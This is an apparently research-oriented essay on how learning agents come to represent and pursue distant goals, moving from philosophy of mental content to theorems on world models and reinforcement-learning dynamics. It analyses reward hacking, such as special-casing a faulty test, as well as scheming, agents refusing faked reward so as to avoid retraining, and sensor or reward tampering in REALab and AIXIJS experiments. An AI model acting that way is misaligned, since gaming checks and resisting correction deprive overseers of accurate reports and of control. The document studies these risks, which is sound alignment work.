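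This is a partial answer to the pointers problem, because it gives conditions under which a human concept must have a counterpart in the AI's model. But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't ensure that a label refers to the right one. In the exact case, $\Lambda$ can be calculated from $X_1$ alone. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are pictures of a bridge from opposite banks, a perfect forgery of both pictures would give the same value of $\Lambda$.

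### Imaginary cases and wider options

Labelled imaginary cases rule out the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever people recorded and labelled for this system, but not the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever people would call a bridge if someone described the scene to them. The second hypothesis fits answers about both imaginary and real scenes. Cohen raises a related objection to having people score imagined histories of an agent's actions and observations. A history might contain code that secretly launches another agent to control what the first one sees. A labeller who didn't understand the code would score the history highly, and the agent would learn that a good world is one that looks good to such a labeller.

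Arbital's page on environmental goals proposes a test using real cases where the reward and the intended result diverge. The designers repeatedly widen the agent's options, each time adding an easier way to get the reward without producing the intended result. At first, the agent receives an extra signal whenever it uses such a shortcut. The designers then turn this signal off and keep widening the options. An agent that had identified the intended cause of its reward would keep producing it, and would use its new abilities to do so more effectively. Requiring this improvement rules out the trivial solution of stopping the agent from learning. As in the apricot example, the test is informative only if no sensor stays permanently out of the agent's reach.

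The first phase supplies labels like the engineer's, and the second tests whether the agent has learned more than a list of forbidden tricks. An agent that passes could still have learned to avoid whatever would have set off the extra signal. To detect this, the designers would need a trick in the second phase that the signal would have missed, and another way to find out whether the agent used it.

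## What makes a learner represent distant causes

The ambiguity in labelled data has a counterpart in animal perception. When a fly passes a frog, light from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, the pattern triggers an internal state, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Every successful catch involves both the fly and the pattern, so what makes the internal state represent the fly rather than the pattern? Philosophers call this the distality problem, because the fly is the distal (more distant) cause of the state and the retinal pattern is a proximal (nearer) one.

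Correlation can't settle whether the state represents the fly or the retinal pattern, since the state follows the pattern at least as closely as it follows the fly. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories relying only on information get distality wrong. Most of the proposed answers add biological function. In the teleological theories surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state represents whatever past selection or learning gave it the function of indicating. This leaves room for mistakes, because a mechanism can fail to perform its function. But it doesn't yet single out the fly, because a visual system can respond to flies only by responding to retinal patterns, so evolution selected it for doing both.

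In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson separates this problem from a dispute about which property the animal represents, such as being a fly, being food, or being small, dark and moving. Everyone in that dispute agrees that the animal represents something in front of it. The apricot robot raises both problems. A photograph held up to its camera tests whether it represents anything beyond the picture, while a wax apricot tests how it classifies an object that is actually present. A robot could represent distant objects and still accept a wax apricot.

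### Many routes to one object

Fred Dretske's answer, in "Misrepresentation" (1986), starts from ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them down to the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. One could say that the bacteria's magnets then misrepresent where the safe sediment is, or equally that their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly. Dretske found no principled way to choose, because the bacteria have only one way of finding the sediment.

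Now suppose an animal can detect the same thing in several ways. In Garson's illustration, a kangaroo rat detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and either one triggers the same internal state. The state can't represent just the snake-shaped retinal image or just the rattle, because each can trigger it without the other. However, it could still represent "this image or that sound", which fits every case as well as "snake" does.

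Dretske argued that if an animal can learn new ways to detect something, its internal state doesn't represent a fixed list of the stimuli that trigger it. If a rat learns to associate a certain smell with snakes, that smell becomes another trigger for the state, and the rat can learn more triggers later. The state has indicated snakes throughout the rat's life, but no fixed list of stimuli covers everything that has triggered it.

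One could object that the list is still finite at any moment, so the state might mean one list today and a longer one tomorrow. Garson replies that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning recruits, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to a particular list. This doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because "whatever stimuli learning recruits" also describes nearby stimuli. To conclude that the state means "snake" instead, one has to add that learning recruited those stimuli because they came from snakes.

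Dretske's condition also seems to imply that inborn perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. This objection matters less for artificial learners, which acquire most of their routes in training.

### Constancy, use and function

Peter Schulte (2018) relied on perceptual constancy instead. A sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room, although very different amounts of light reach the eye. Many retinal patterns can therefore accompany the same internal state, while the property of the paper stays the same. To rule out the possibility that the state represents the long list of patterns, Schulte added that a state represents its least disjunctive normal cause, which is roughly the one that takes the fewest "or"s to describe. Garson objects that Schulte added this rule only to get the right answer, whereas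 Dretske's open-ended list follows from a fact about how some animals learn. Balthazar argues from the chemistry of colour that, even with this rule, Schulte's account fails to show that the state represents a distant cause.

Ruth Millikan argues that what an animal's internal state represents depends on how the rest of the animal uses it. The frog's tongue mechanism has the function of feeding the frog, and in the past it did so when the state that triggers it coincided with food. Light and retinal patterns don't feed frogs, so the state represents food.

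Paul Pietroski challenged Millikan's theory with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu detect red and enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's internal state represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this implication of her theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whatever the state represents, the kimu pursues red even when doing so leads it to the snorf, so what a creature pursues can differ from what made the trait spread.

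Karen Neander's theory of representation combines information with function. Evolution selected the frog's visual system for responding to retinal patterns because that was a means of responding to things in front of the frog, not the other way round. The frog's visual state therefore represents the thing, not the pattern. Schulte offers a counterexample in which an insect turns red when it eats potassium. If toads evolved to catch red insects because toads need potassium, then responding to red was a means of responding to potassium, and by Neander's test the toad's state should represent potassium. That conflicts with her view that perceptual states represent visible features.

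### Environments that mislead

Dretske's argument requires animals that have many routes to detecting the same thing, and Kim Sterelny explained why some animals would have them. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny points out that one cue is enough when it reliably accompanies whatever matters to the animal. But prey hide, predators disguise themselves and rivals send false signals, so an animal that depends on one cue is easy to fool. Such environments favour what Sterelny calls robust tracking, in which an animal uses several cues to track the same feature of the world.

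Nicholas Shea's theory of representation includes a related condition, that a system must produce its results in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition, while one that also responds to light barely meets it. Two cues are much less than Dretske asked for, and a forger could fake both. A robot that checks colour and firmness would reject a hard wax copy but accept a soft rubber one. Each added cue makes forgery harder, and how distant a cause the robot tracks depends on which forgeries it has had to detect.

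### What adaptable agents must have learned

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about a closely related question: what information must a successful agent's policy contain?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe the environment as a causal network, a causal diagram that also gives each variable a probability given its causes. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, which earns a utility. The theorem makes these assumptions:

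- The network includes all common causes, and each variable has finitely many values.
- The decision doesn't change any environment variable on which the utility depends. Classifying a picture meets this condition, but moving an apricot doesn't.
- The best policy depends on how probable the environment's various states are.
- The utility function is known.
- The agent knows which shift in the environment has occurred and chooses the best policy after each one. The shifts cover every random mixture of "local interventions", which set or transform a variable without regard to the others.

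For almost all such problems, the agent's policies then determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable never affects expected utility. If the agent's expected utility is at most $\delta$ below the best possible, the policies determine an approximate network. Its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and it may lack some weak causal links.

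A small example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose the robot must serve or discard a fruit it can't see. Serving a real apricot earns 1, serving a wax one loses 1 and discarding earns nothing, so the robot should serve if the fruit is more likely real than not. An experimenter announces that, with probability $q$, they have replaced the fruit with wax. If nine fruits in ten were real beforehand, the probability of a real one is now $0.9(1-q)$, and the best choice changes from serving to discarding at $q = 4/9$. If the experimenter sees the robot switch there, they can calculate the original 0.9. The proof uses switching points like this to recover the rest of the network.

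*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, so it can cover robots that move apricots.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the goals and kept the environment fixed. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and unchanging probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy. Someone gives it goals made of up to $n$ steps, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For $n$ above 1 and $\delta$ below 1, the policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with

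$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action works 90% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.32 for three-step goals and within 0.032 for 201-step goals. The proof again uses switching points. The agent chooses between two goals, such as "succeed at most $k$ times in a series of attempts" and "succeed more than $k$ times", and the proof finds the $k$ at which the agent's choice changes.

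The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy, even if optimal, need not contain any information about the probabilities. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from them still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

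| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
| What the agent observes | Some of the variables | The full state |
| What its policy determines | Causal links and probabilities upstream of the utility | Transition probabilities |

An agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. An agent that knows only its original environment's transition probabilities can plan for any goal there, but those probabilities generally don't show which of two simultaneous features causes the other.

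### When the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues avoided the distality problem by letting the agent see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed that assumption and allowed random policies, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent has to choose the more achievable goal at the start, but moving at random is good enough after that, since there is no time limit. It may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

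*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals of that kind, in which the agent bets on what it will observe after certain actions. Suppose the robot has taken a fruit from either a bowl of real apricots or a bowl of wax ones, and the two kinds look identical on the plate. If squeezing is as reliable as in the earlier example, a robot that remembers which bowl the fruit came from can bet correctly 95% of the time on whether it will give. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must bet the same way in both, so it averages 50%. Nayebi proves that an agent can do well on such bets on average only if its memory distinguishes histories that call for opposite, confident predictions.

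This gives the agent a reason to remember more than its current observation, but it need not recover the hidden dynamics, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations. The theorems also don't imply that it must make distinctions its tasks never test, such as between the world and a perfect delusion box.

The philosophical arguments and the theorems broadly suggest that a learner is more likely to represent an object when it must detect that object through varied and changing signals, and when relying on any single signal would sometimes make it fail. To train the robot this way, we would replace its cameras, change the lighting and introduce fake fruit, in tasks that depend on which fruits are real. The theorems require a far wider range of shifts or goals than any real training covers, so they support this approach but don't guarantee that a particular training programme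 would work.

### Knowing about the apricot and wanting it

A learner that meets the condition may still not pursue what it represents. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem proves a model is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it in any specific way. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse to their main result, showing that a complete causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility defined on its variables. A robot that knows how the fruit, the observer and the button affect its reward could use that knowledge to serve apricots or to press the button.

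The theorem about shifts implies that a robot pursuing reward may have to learn about apricots. In the ordinary setup, the fruit affects the reward, so a robot that kept its reward high through enough shifts would have to model the fruit. An accurate representation of apricots inside a robot is therefore poor evidence that the robot wants them. A robot that does want them may also model its camera, as Hibbard's agents modelled the delusion box.

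The distality problem also arises in deciding what a desire is for. David Papineau proposed that a desire is for the effect that led evolution or learning to favour it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a desire for food leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients, then to greater fitness, and evolution favoured the desire because of all three effects. Papineau's solution is to count only the desire's most specific function, but philosophers dispute whether this removes the ambiguity. The robot's training has a similar chain, from the apricot to the observer's belief, then to the button, then to the reward.

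Dretske's argument can narrow down what the robot's goal could be. If the designers keep changing the cameras, the observers and the way they deliver rewards, no particular picture or button will accompany every success, which can rule out these intermediate signals as the goal. But the reward itself will still be there each time, and so will the approval of whatever process assigns it. These changes can't separate the apricot from the reward if the two always occur together. Which of them the robot comes to pursue then depends on how training selects among motives that earn the same reward, and the variety of its environments may affect that selection too.

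## Which motives reinforcement learning selects

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. In a simple training algorithm, reward is only a multiplier. After the agent takes action $a$ with history $h$, the algorithm changes the agent's internal settings $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

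Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action, $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time by strengthening the computations that led to it. This works even if the agent has no concept of reward.

Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves habits into an agent. Turner's example is a robot that is rewarded for picking up trash. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes one of the robot's computations as a rule that starts a grabbing routine whenever the trash detector is active near the centre of view. The reward strengthens that rule.

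If the apricot robot learned this way and later found out about the button, it might even have a reason not to press it. The reward from pressing would strengthen button-pressing, and the robot would then serve less of the fruit it wants to serve.

The argument shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but reward-seeking could still be likely. If the computation "the observer will press the button if I put this here" leads to a rewarded action, the update strengthens that computation too.

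### Why a capable learner might pursue reward

A robot with separate habits for serving fruit and washing dishes has no habit to follow when it first enters a laundry room. But if it also has a motive to get reward, and can work out what the observer will reward there, it can act on that motive at once. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that whenever this happens in training, the general motive is strengthened relative to the narrow habits. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns, which help with many texts, instead of memorising each text. Cohen illustrates the same idea with an agent that must learn from the score how to play each new video game.

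Reward is also a simple target. An agent that wants reward for its own sake can pursue it directly, without first working out, as an agent that wants long-term power must, that earning reward now will help it gain power later. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen suggests that training may gradually remove this extra reasoning if it never changes the agent's choices.

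However, narrow habits may be enough if training uses only a few kinds of reward function. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay, describes the limiting case, in which a model memorises a good action for every training situation and earns full reward without ever thinking about reward. The essay also notes that reasoning about reward has emerged in a real training run without anyone deliberately training it in, so both outcomes are possible.

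### Tracing how a motive gets selected

In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, a computation's influence is how much an agent's actions would change without that computation. A motive to get X is a computation that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to X. Training selects a motive if the actions it favours cause the motive to gain influence.

They draw this process as a causal graph, using a coding agent as the example. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a program that rates its answers. The agent's actions affect both, and the resulting reward determines which motives still have influence at deployment, when the agent does useful work. That influence can have later effects, such as giving the agent money or power.

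We can estimate how fit a motive is by finding its target on the graph and asking whether an agent that competently pursued that target would increase the motive's influence. Several very different targets pass this test.

| Motive | Target in the coding example | Why training favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence at deployment | The target is influence itself or a close cause of it |
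| Scheming | Something obtainable only later, such as long-term power | The agent needs influence at deployment to get it |
| A well-tuned mixture | Passing tests, pleasing the reward model and so on | Together these produce all of the reward |
| The intended motive | Code that does what the user wants | It earns full reward only if the reward is accurate |

Errors in the reward matter in the last row. Suppose one of ten tests wrongly rejects correct code. An agent that wants correct code passes nine tests, while a reward-seeking agent passes all ten by adding a special case for the faulty one, so training slightly favours the reward-seeking agent. If someone repairs the test, both agents pass all ten and this selection pressure disappears. It also disappears if the developers instruct the agent to do whatever the tests reward, an approach called inoculation prompting.

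How much training strengthens other motives depends on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the file that records its rewards. While it can raise that number only by passing tests, training strengthens this motive. Once it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, editing doesn't strengthen the motive.

Training on a faulty test can also change what the agent believes. An agent that wants to help its developers may lose reward for refusing to write the special case. It could keep the same motive but conclude that the developers want special cases. Unlike a reward-seeker, it might stop writing them if the developers convinced it otherwise.

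### What decides between equally fit motives

Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to Bayesian updating. If two motives earn the same reward in every training situation, their starting odds decide between them, as with the two hypotheses about bridges. Mallen and Shlegeris use "priors" loosely, for everything other than selection that affects which motive an agent ends up with:

- **Earlier training.** Much of a language model's behaviour comes from imitating text before reinforcement learning begins. A model can't learn from a trick it never tries, so many finish training without exploiting faults that would have earned them more reward.
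- **Simplicity.** One general motive may take fewer internal settings to represent than a large collection of habits. This favours fitness-seeking and scheming.
- **Number.** An agent could scheme for any of a vast number of long-term goals, while few targets lie close to reward.
- **Speed.** Habits need the least reasoning, and wanting reward for its own sake needs less than wanting it as a means to something else.
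- **Salience.** Developers describe the intended motive to the model, and people's writing already contains many examples of it.

These considerations conflict, and nobody has measured their relative weights. The model therefore shows which motives training could easily produce, but not how probable each one is. Nor does it imply that the fittest motive always wins, because training stops long before behaviour is optimal. An intended motive that misses the reward on one test in ten could still have most of the influence on behaviour, with a few narrow habits earning the reward in the remaining cases.

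### Targets close to reward

The fitness-seeking row of the table covers several motives. Mallen distinguishes three in *Fitness-Seekers*.

An agent may want reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Or it may want the credit that training assigns to its current action. In basic algorithms this credit is the discounted sum of later rewards, called the return:

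$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.6 now or wait one step for a reward of 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. The current action's return is 0.6 if the agent takes the reward now and 0.5 if it waits. An agent that wants the highest return takes the 0.6, but one that wants the largest total reward for the episode waits. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, and in that case Mallen expects the two agents to behave identically.

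The third possibility is that an agent wants to be deployed, or more exactly, that it has a motive to do whatever preserves that motive's influence. Developers might tell an agent truthfully that it will get a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker that believed them would accept, even though this would reveal its motive. An agent that wanted deployment would refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it.

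Turning down an offer of faked reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent cares about its task. If developers repeatedly used such offers to train away reward-seeking, they could end up with agents that want to be deployed, or with reward-seekers that no longer believe the offers.

Mallen and Shlegeris mention another possibility, that training attaches an agent's motives to internal activity that normally accompanies success, much as people's motives attach to pleasure. Such an agent would usually behave like a reward-seeker, but it would choose to enter the experience machine.

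### Competition in one environment

*Physics of RL* turns the argument about selection into a small mathematical model. It sorts the agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability of an attempt with such reasoning, $R$ the expected reward from those attempts, and $L$ the expected reward from the rest. The essay calls $L$ the local skill, since it may consist of habits that work only in one environment. The agent's overall expected reward is

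$$J = pR + (1-p)L.$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and each is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of an underlying variable: $p=\sigma(z)$, $R=\sigma(x)$ and $L=\sigma(y)$. If training moves each variable in the direction that raises $J$, then

$$\dot z = p(1-p)(R-L), \qquad \dot x = \alpha\,p\,R(1-R), \qquad \dot y = \beta\,(1-p)\,L(1-L),$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The first equation increases reasoning about reward whenever it brings more reward than local skill does. The other two improve each skill according to how often the agent uses it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the skills' "learnabilities", measured relative to how fast $p$ can change. Both skills can eventually reach 1, so the agent can succeed either way.

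Suppose the agent reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.5 and the others earn 0.1, so reasoning about reward starts with a large advantage. With $\alpha = 1$, solving the equations for two values of $\beta$ gives opposite results.

| | Local skill learns quickly ($\beta = 1$) | Local skill learns slowly ($\beta = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| Local skill | Overtakes at about $t = 13$ | Still about 0.12 at $t = 215$ |
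| Reasoning about reward | Peaks at 1.04% of attempts, then declines | Reaches 50% of attempts at about $t = 215$, then keeps rising |

The advantage of reasoning about reward has little effect at first because the agent rarely reasons that way. $1/p$ starts at 100 and, while $p$ is small, falls at a rate of roughly $R-L$. When local skill improves quickly, $1/p$ falls by less than 4 before the advantage disappears. When it improves slowly, the advantage lasts long enough for reasoning about reward to take over.

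If attempts that use reasoning about reward start out as good as those that use local skill, reinforcement learning can still favor reasoning about reward if it improves faster. But only one attempt in a hundred uses it, so its learnability must be more than 99 times that of local skill to keep up.

In the model, an attempt is reward-seeking whether the agent wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so the model can't distinguish the reward-seekers in Mallen and Shlegeris's table from the schemers. It also assumes that practising one skill doesn't improve the other. The essay suggests that local skills would in practice help an agent that reasons about reward, since knowing what the grader rewards is little use to an agent that can't do it. Including this effect in the model would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

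### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

What an agent learns in one environment can carry over to others. Suppose there are $N$ equally similar environments, and that a change in one produces a fraction $c$ of that change in each of the rest. The fraction can differ for the habit of reasoning about reward ($c_p$), for skill at it ($c_R$) and for local skill ($c_L$). The equations keep the same form, but the learnabilities become

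$$\alpha_N = \alpha\,\frac{1+(N-1)c_R}{1+(N-1)c_p}, \qquad \beta_N = \beta\,\frac{1+(N-1)c_L}{1+(N-1)c_p}.$$

If $c_p$ and $c_R$ are both 0.1 and local skill does not transfer at all, then with 991 environments $\alpha_N$ is still 1, but $\beta_N$ falls from 1 to 0.01. The first column of the table shows the case before this change, and the second shows the case after it. The agent learns each local skill as fast as before, but its habit of reasoning about reward grows 100 times faster because every environment contributes to it.

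Under these assumptions, a habit that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds the same relationship, a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. It also finds a similar pattern in simulations where environments differ in how similar they are to each other and in how skilled the agent is at the start.

The effect occurs when reasoning about reward gives an agent a skill advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the skills it competes with.

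The second condition is doubtful because many useful skills transfer well too. One reader pointed out that arithmetic works in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. If $c_L$ equals $c_p$, $\beta_N$ equals $\beta$ for any number of environments. Local skill then keeps its original speed relative to the habit, and diversity helps reward-seeking only if $c_R$ is larger. If honest skills transfer better than the habit, diversity can even work against reward-seeking. Reading instructions carefully and checking one's own work could be such skills.

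The first condition depends on the reward. If the observer always recognises wax and the robot already understands its task, a robot that thinks about the observer does little better than one that thinks only about fruit. If the observer accepts wax and wax is easier to supply, the robot that thinks about the observer has an advantage. Varied training with an accurate reward should therefore be less likely to produce reward-seeking than equally varied training with a reward the agent can exploit.

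In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al.), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It applies to traits in general, whereas *Physics of RL* concentrates on one. Van der Weij and colleagues verified it empirically across several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that making training more varied, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

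Holding computing power fixed makes the prediction more relevant to developers, who have limited budgets. Each added environment leaves the agent fewer attempts in the others, so it gets less practice at habits that work only in those. But the prediction is that training favours general strategies as a class, which doesn't by itself imply that reward-seeking will beat an honest strategy that is just as general.

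Evidence on whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

### The cost of thinking about reward

Reasoning takes time, and developers sometimes penalise long answers. *Physics of RL* leaves this out, and a reader objected that including it could change the outcome. If an agent still needs the local skill in every environment, reasoning about reward only adds time, and training should favour improving the local skill instead. But learning hundreds of local skills also takes a lot of training, so if reasoning about reward could replace them, that would be a reason to expect training to favour it.

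A fixed cost $k$ for each attempt that includes such reasoning changes the first equation to

$$\dot z = p(1-p)(R-k-L).$$

Once both skills are close to 1, the bracket is about $-k$, so reasoning about reward declines. This could explain why an agent would reason about its grader while a task is new and stop after mastering it.

Reward-seeking can still persist if it takes over early. In the second column of the table, local skill is only about 0.12 when half of all attempts include reasoning about reward. From then on, the agent practises local skill less and less, so $L$ may take a very long time to exceed $R-k$. Subtracting $k$ in every attempt matters most if local skill gets enough practice to rival reward-seeking.

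### Planning ahead and changing the reward

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that the essay's distinction between reasoning about reward and merely earning it combines two separate questions: whether the agent plans ahead, and whether it treats the process that produces its reward as something it can change. Byrnes's example is an agent meant to make a person healthier, with a reward computed from the person's heart rate, sleep and steps.

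| | Tries to change the reward process | Treats the reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Waits until nobody can stop it, then sets its reward to the maximum | Waits until nobody can stop it, then forces the person to exercise |
| **Doesn't plan ahead** | Tampers slightly by chance, gets reward and gradually tampers more | Pressures the person slightly by chance, gets reward and gradually applies more pressure |

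Whether an agent cares about the world depends more on its column than on its row. An agent in the right-hand column wants the person's body to be in a certain state, so a faked heart rate might not satisfy it. Its goal is about the world but isn't the one the designer intended. The row affects how much warning people get, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead will show small amounts of the behaviour first.

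The essay's author replied that the model was not meant to settle how an agent thinks of reward. The agent might ask what the grader wants, what will change its own internal settings, or what number is stored in a certain part of memory. It might also ask what a good grader would reward, and then behave well. The share of attempts that mention reward therefore doesn't show whether an agent would tamper with it. Testing that requires a situation where these ways of thinking about reward lead to different actions.

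### How the starting point can decide the outcome

The equations can also take two almost identical agents to different outcomes. Suppose both kinds of attempt earn the same at first and are equally easy to improve. An agent that reasons about reward in 51% of its attempts practises that skill slightly more, so the skill improves slightly faster and the agent uses it more often. An agent that starts at 49% drifts the other way. In general, when the two skills start equal, reasoning about reward gains ground only if

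$$p_0 > \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is its initial probability. If its learnability is 50 times that of local skill, the boundary is about 2%, so agents that start at 1.5% and 2.5% move in opposite directions under the same reward.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the alignment research group Geodesic, calls this kind of feedback "rich-get-richer dynamics". Geodesic studies how a language model's earlier training on text and examples affects its later reinforcement learning. If small differences from that earlier training can decide which motive becomes dominant, it may be easier to influence the model's motives at that stage than to correct them after long reinforcement learning.

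*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) extends this account to any number of competing motives. High reward for a behaviour makes the model better at it, strengthens the motive behind it, and weakens the other motives the model might have acted on in the same situation. Puria therefore recommends asking whether a change to training affects a model's actions or its motives, and cautions that the effects on motives are hard to predict.

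Feedback of this kind can also protect an intended motive. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that tries a trick early in training, gets caught a few times and stops trying it, so it never discovers a subtler version that would have earned more reward. They think it somewhat plausible that real training depends on its history in this way. If so, comparing how fit different motives are would be a poor way to predict which one an agent ends up with.

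### Motives that change without reward

All these models treat reward as the main cause of changes in motives. An agent that can reason about its own motives may also revise them, for example after noticing that two of them conflict. Mallen has since said that the behavioral selection model should have emphasized this omission more, and that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives.

Evolution explains some of what people want, but much of it comes from culture, which spreads through imitation and argument. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how something similar could happen in AI systems if every running copy of a model can read from and write to a shared memory. A note that one copy leaves there could change what the others pursue, even if training never rewarded the new goal.

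## Experiments with small agents that can alter their sensors

Nobody can look up what a large model pursues, so it is hard to check which motives training has selected. In a small simulated world, the experimenter knows the true state at every step. They can also give the agent access to its own signal or withhold it, make tampering easier or harder to discover, and change where the feedback comes from, while keeping everything else the same.

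### A tile and a pair of blocks

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built versions of AIXI and related agents that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward, while another tile works like a delusion box and replaces every later reward with a number of about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the delusion tile comes within six steps, then heads straight for that tile. After that, every action earns the same reward, and the agent stops doing anything useful. Aslanides does not report how often this happens, and the agent reached the tile by planning, so the demonstration illustrates the theory of ideal agents more than it tests what training produces.

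Most simulators deliver reward through a channel the agent can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that protection. An agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world, and its feedback passes through two blocks on the floor. A program writes a number by placing one block at a certain distance from the other, called the base block, and the agent learns from the distance it reads. If the agent has pushed the base block five units away, it reads 6 when the program writes 1, and every later reading is also five too high. Moving the other block corrupts only the next reading.

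The experimenters can compare the number written with the number read, but they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from clumsiness. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline that has no reason to tamper.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a remedy. A supervisor scores each action by its long-term consequences, so the agent needs only to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. Its settings then change by

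$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(A_k + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

Here $A_k$ is the supervisor's approval of $k$ in the current state $s$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c$ is the amount that the state following $a$ adds to the reading. This is the update behind Turner's argument about reward, except that it strengthens the action the agent asked about.

Suppose fetching an apple deserves approval of 1 and moving a block deserves 0, but moving the block adds 10 to the approval the agent reads. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes reads 10 for moving the block and 1 for fetching, so it learns to move the block. Under decoupled approval, an agent that moves the block with probability $p$ reads $1 + 10p$ on average when it asks about fetching and $10p$ when it asks about moving. Fetching stays ahead by 1, however often the agent tampers. In general, the corruption contributes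 to the average update its average size multiplied by the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which is always zero.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. An action that raised the score only for questions about itself would violate this assumption. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, and it doesn't strictly hold in their own simulated world.

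In the main task, each small apple is worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the number read ever differs from the number written by more than 10. The experiments used both policy-gradient methods, like the rule above, and Q-learning.

| Source of feedback | Episodes with tampering | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|
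| Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

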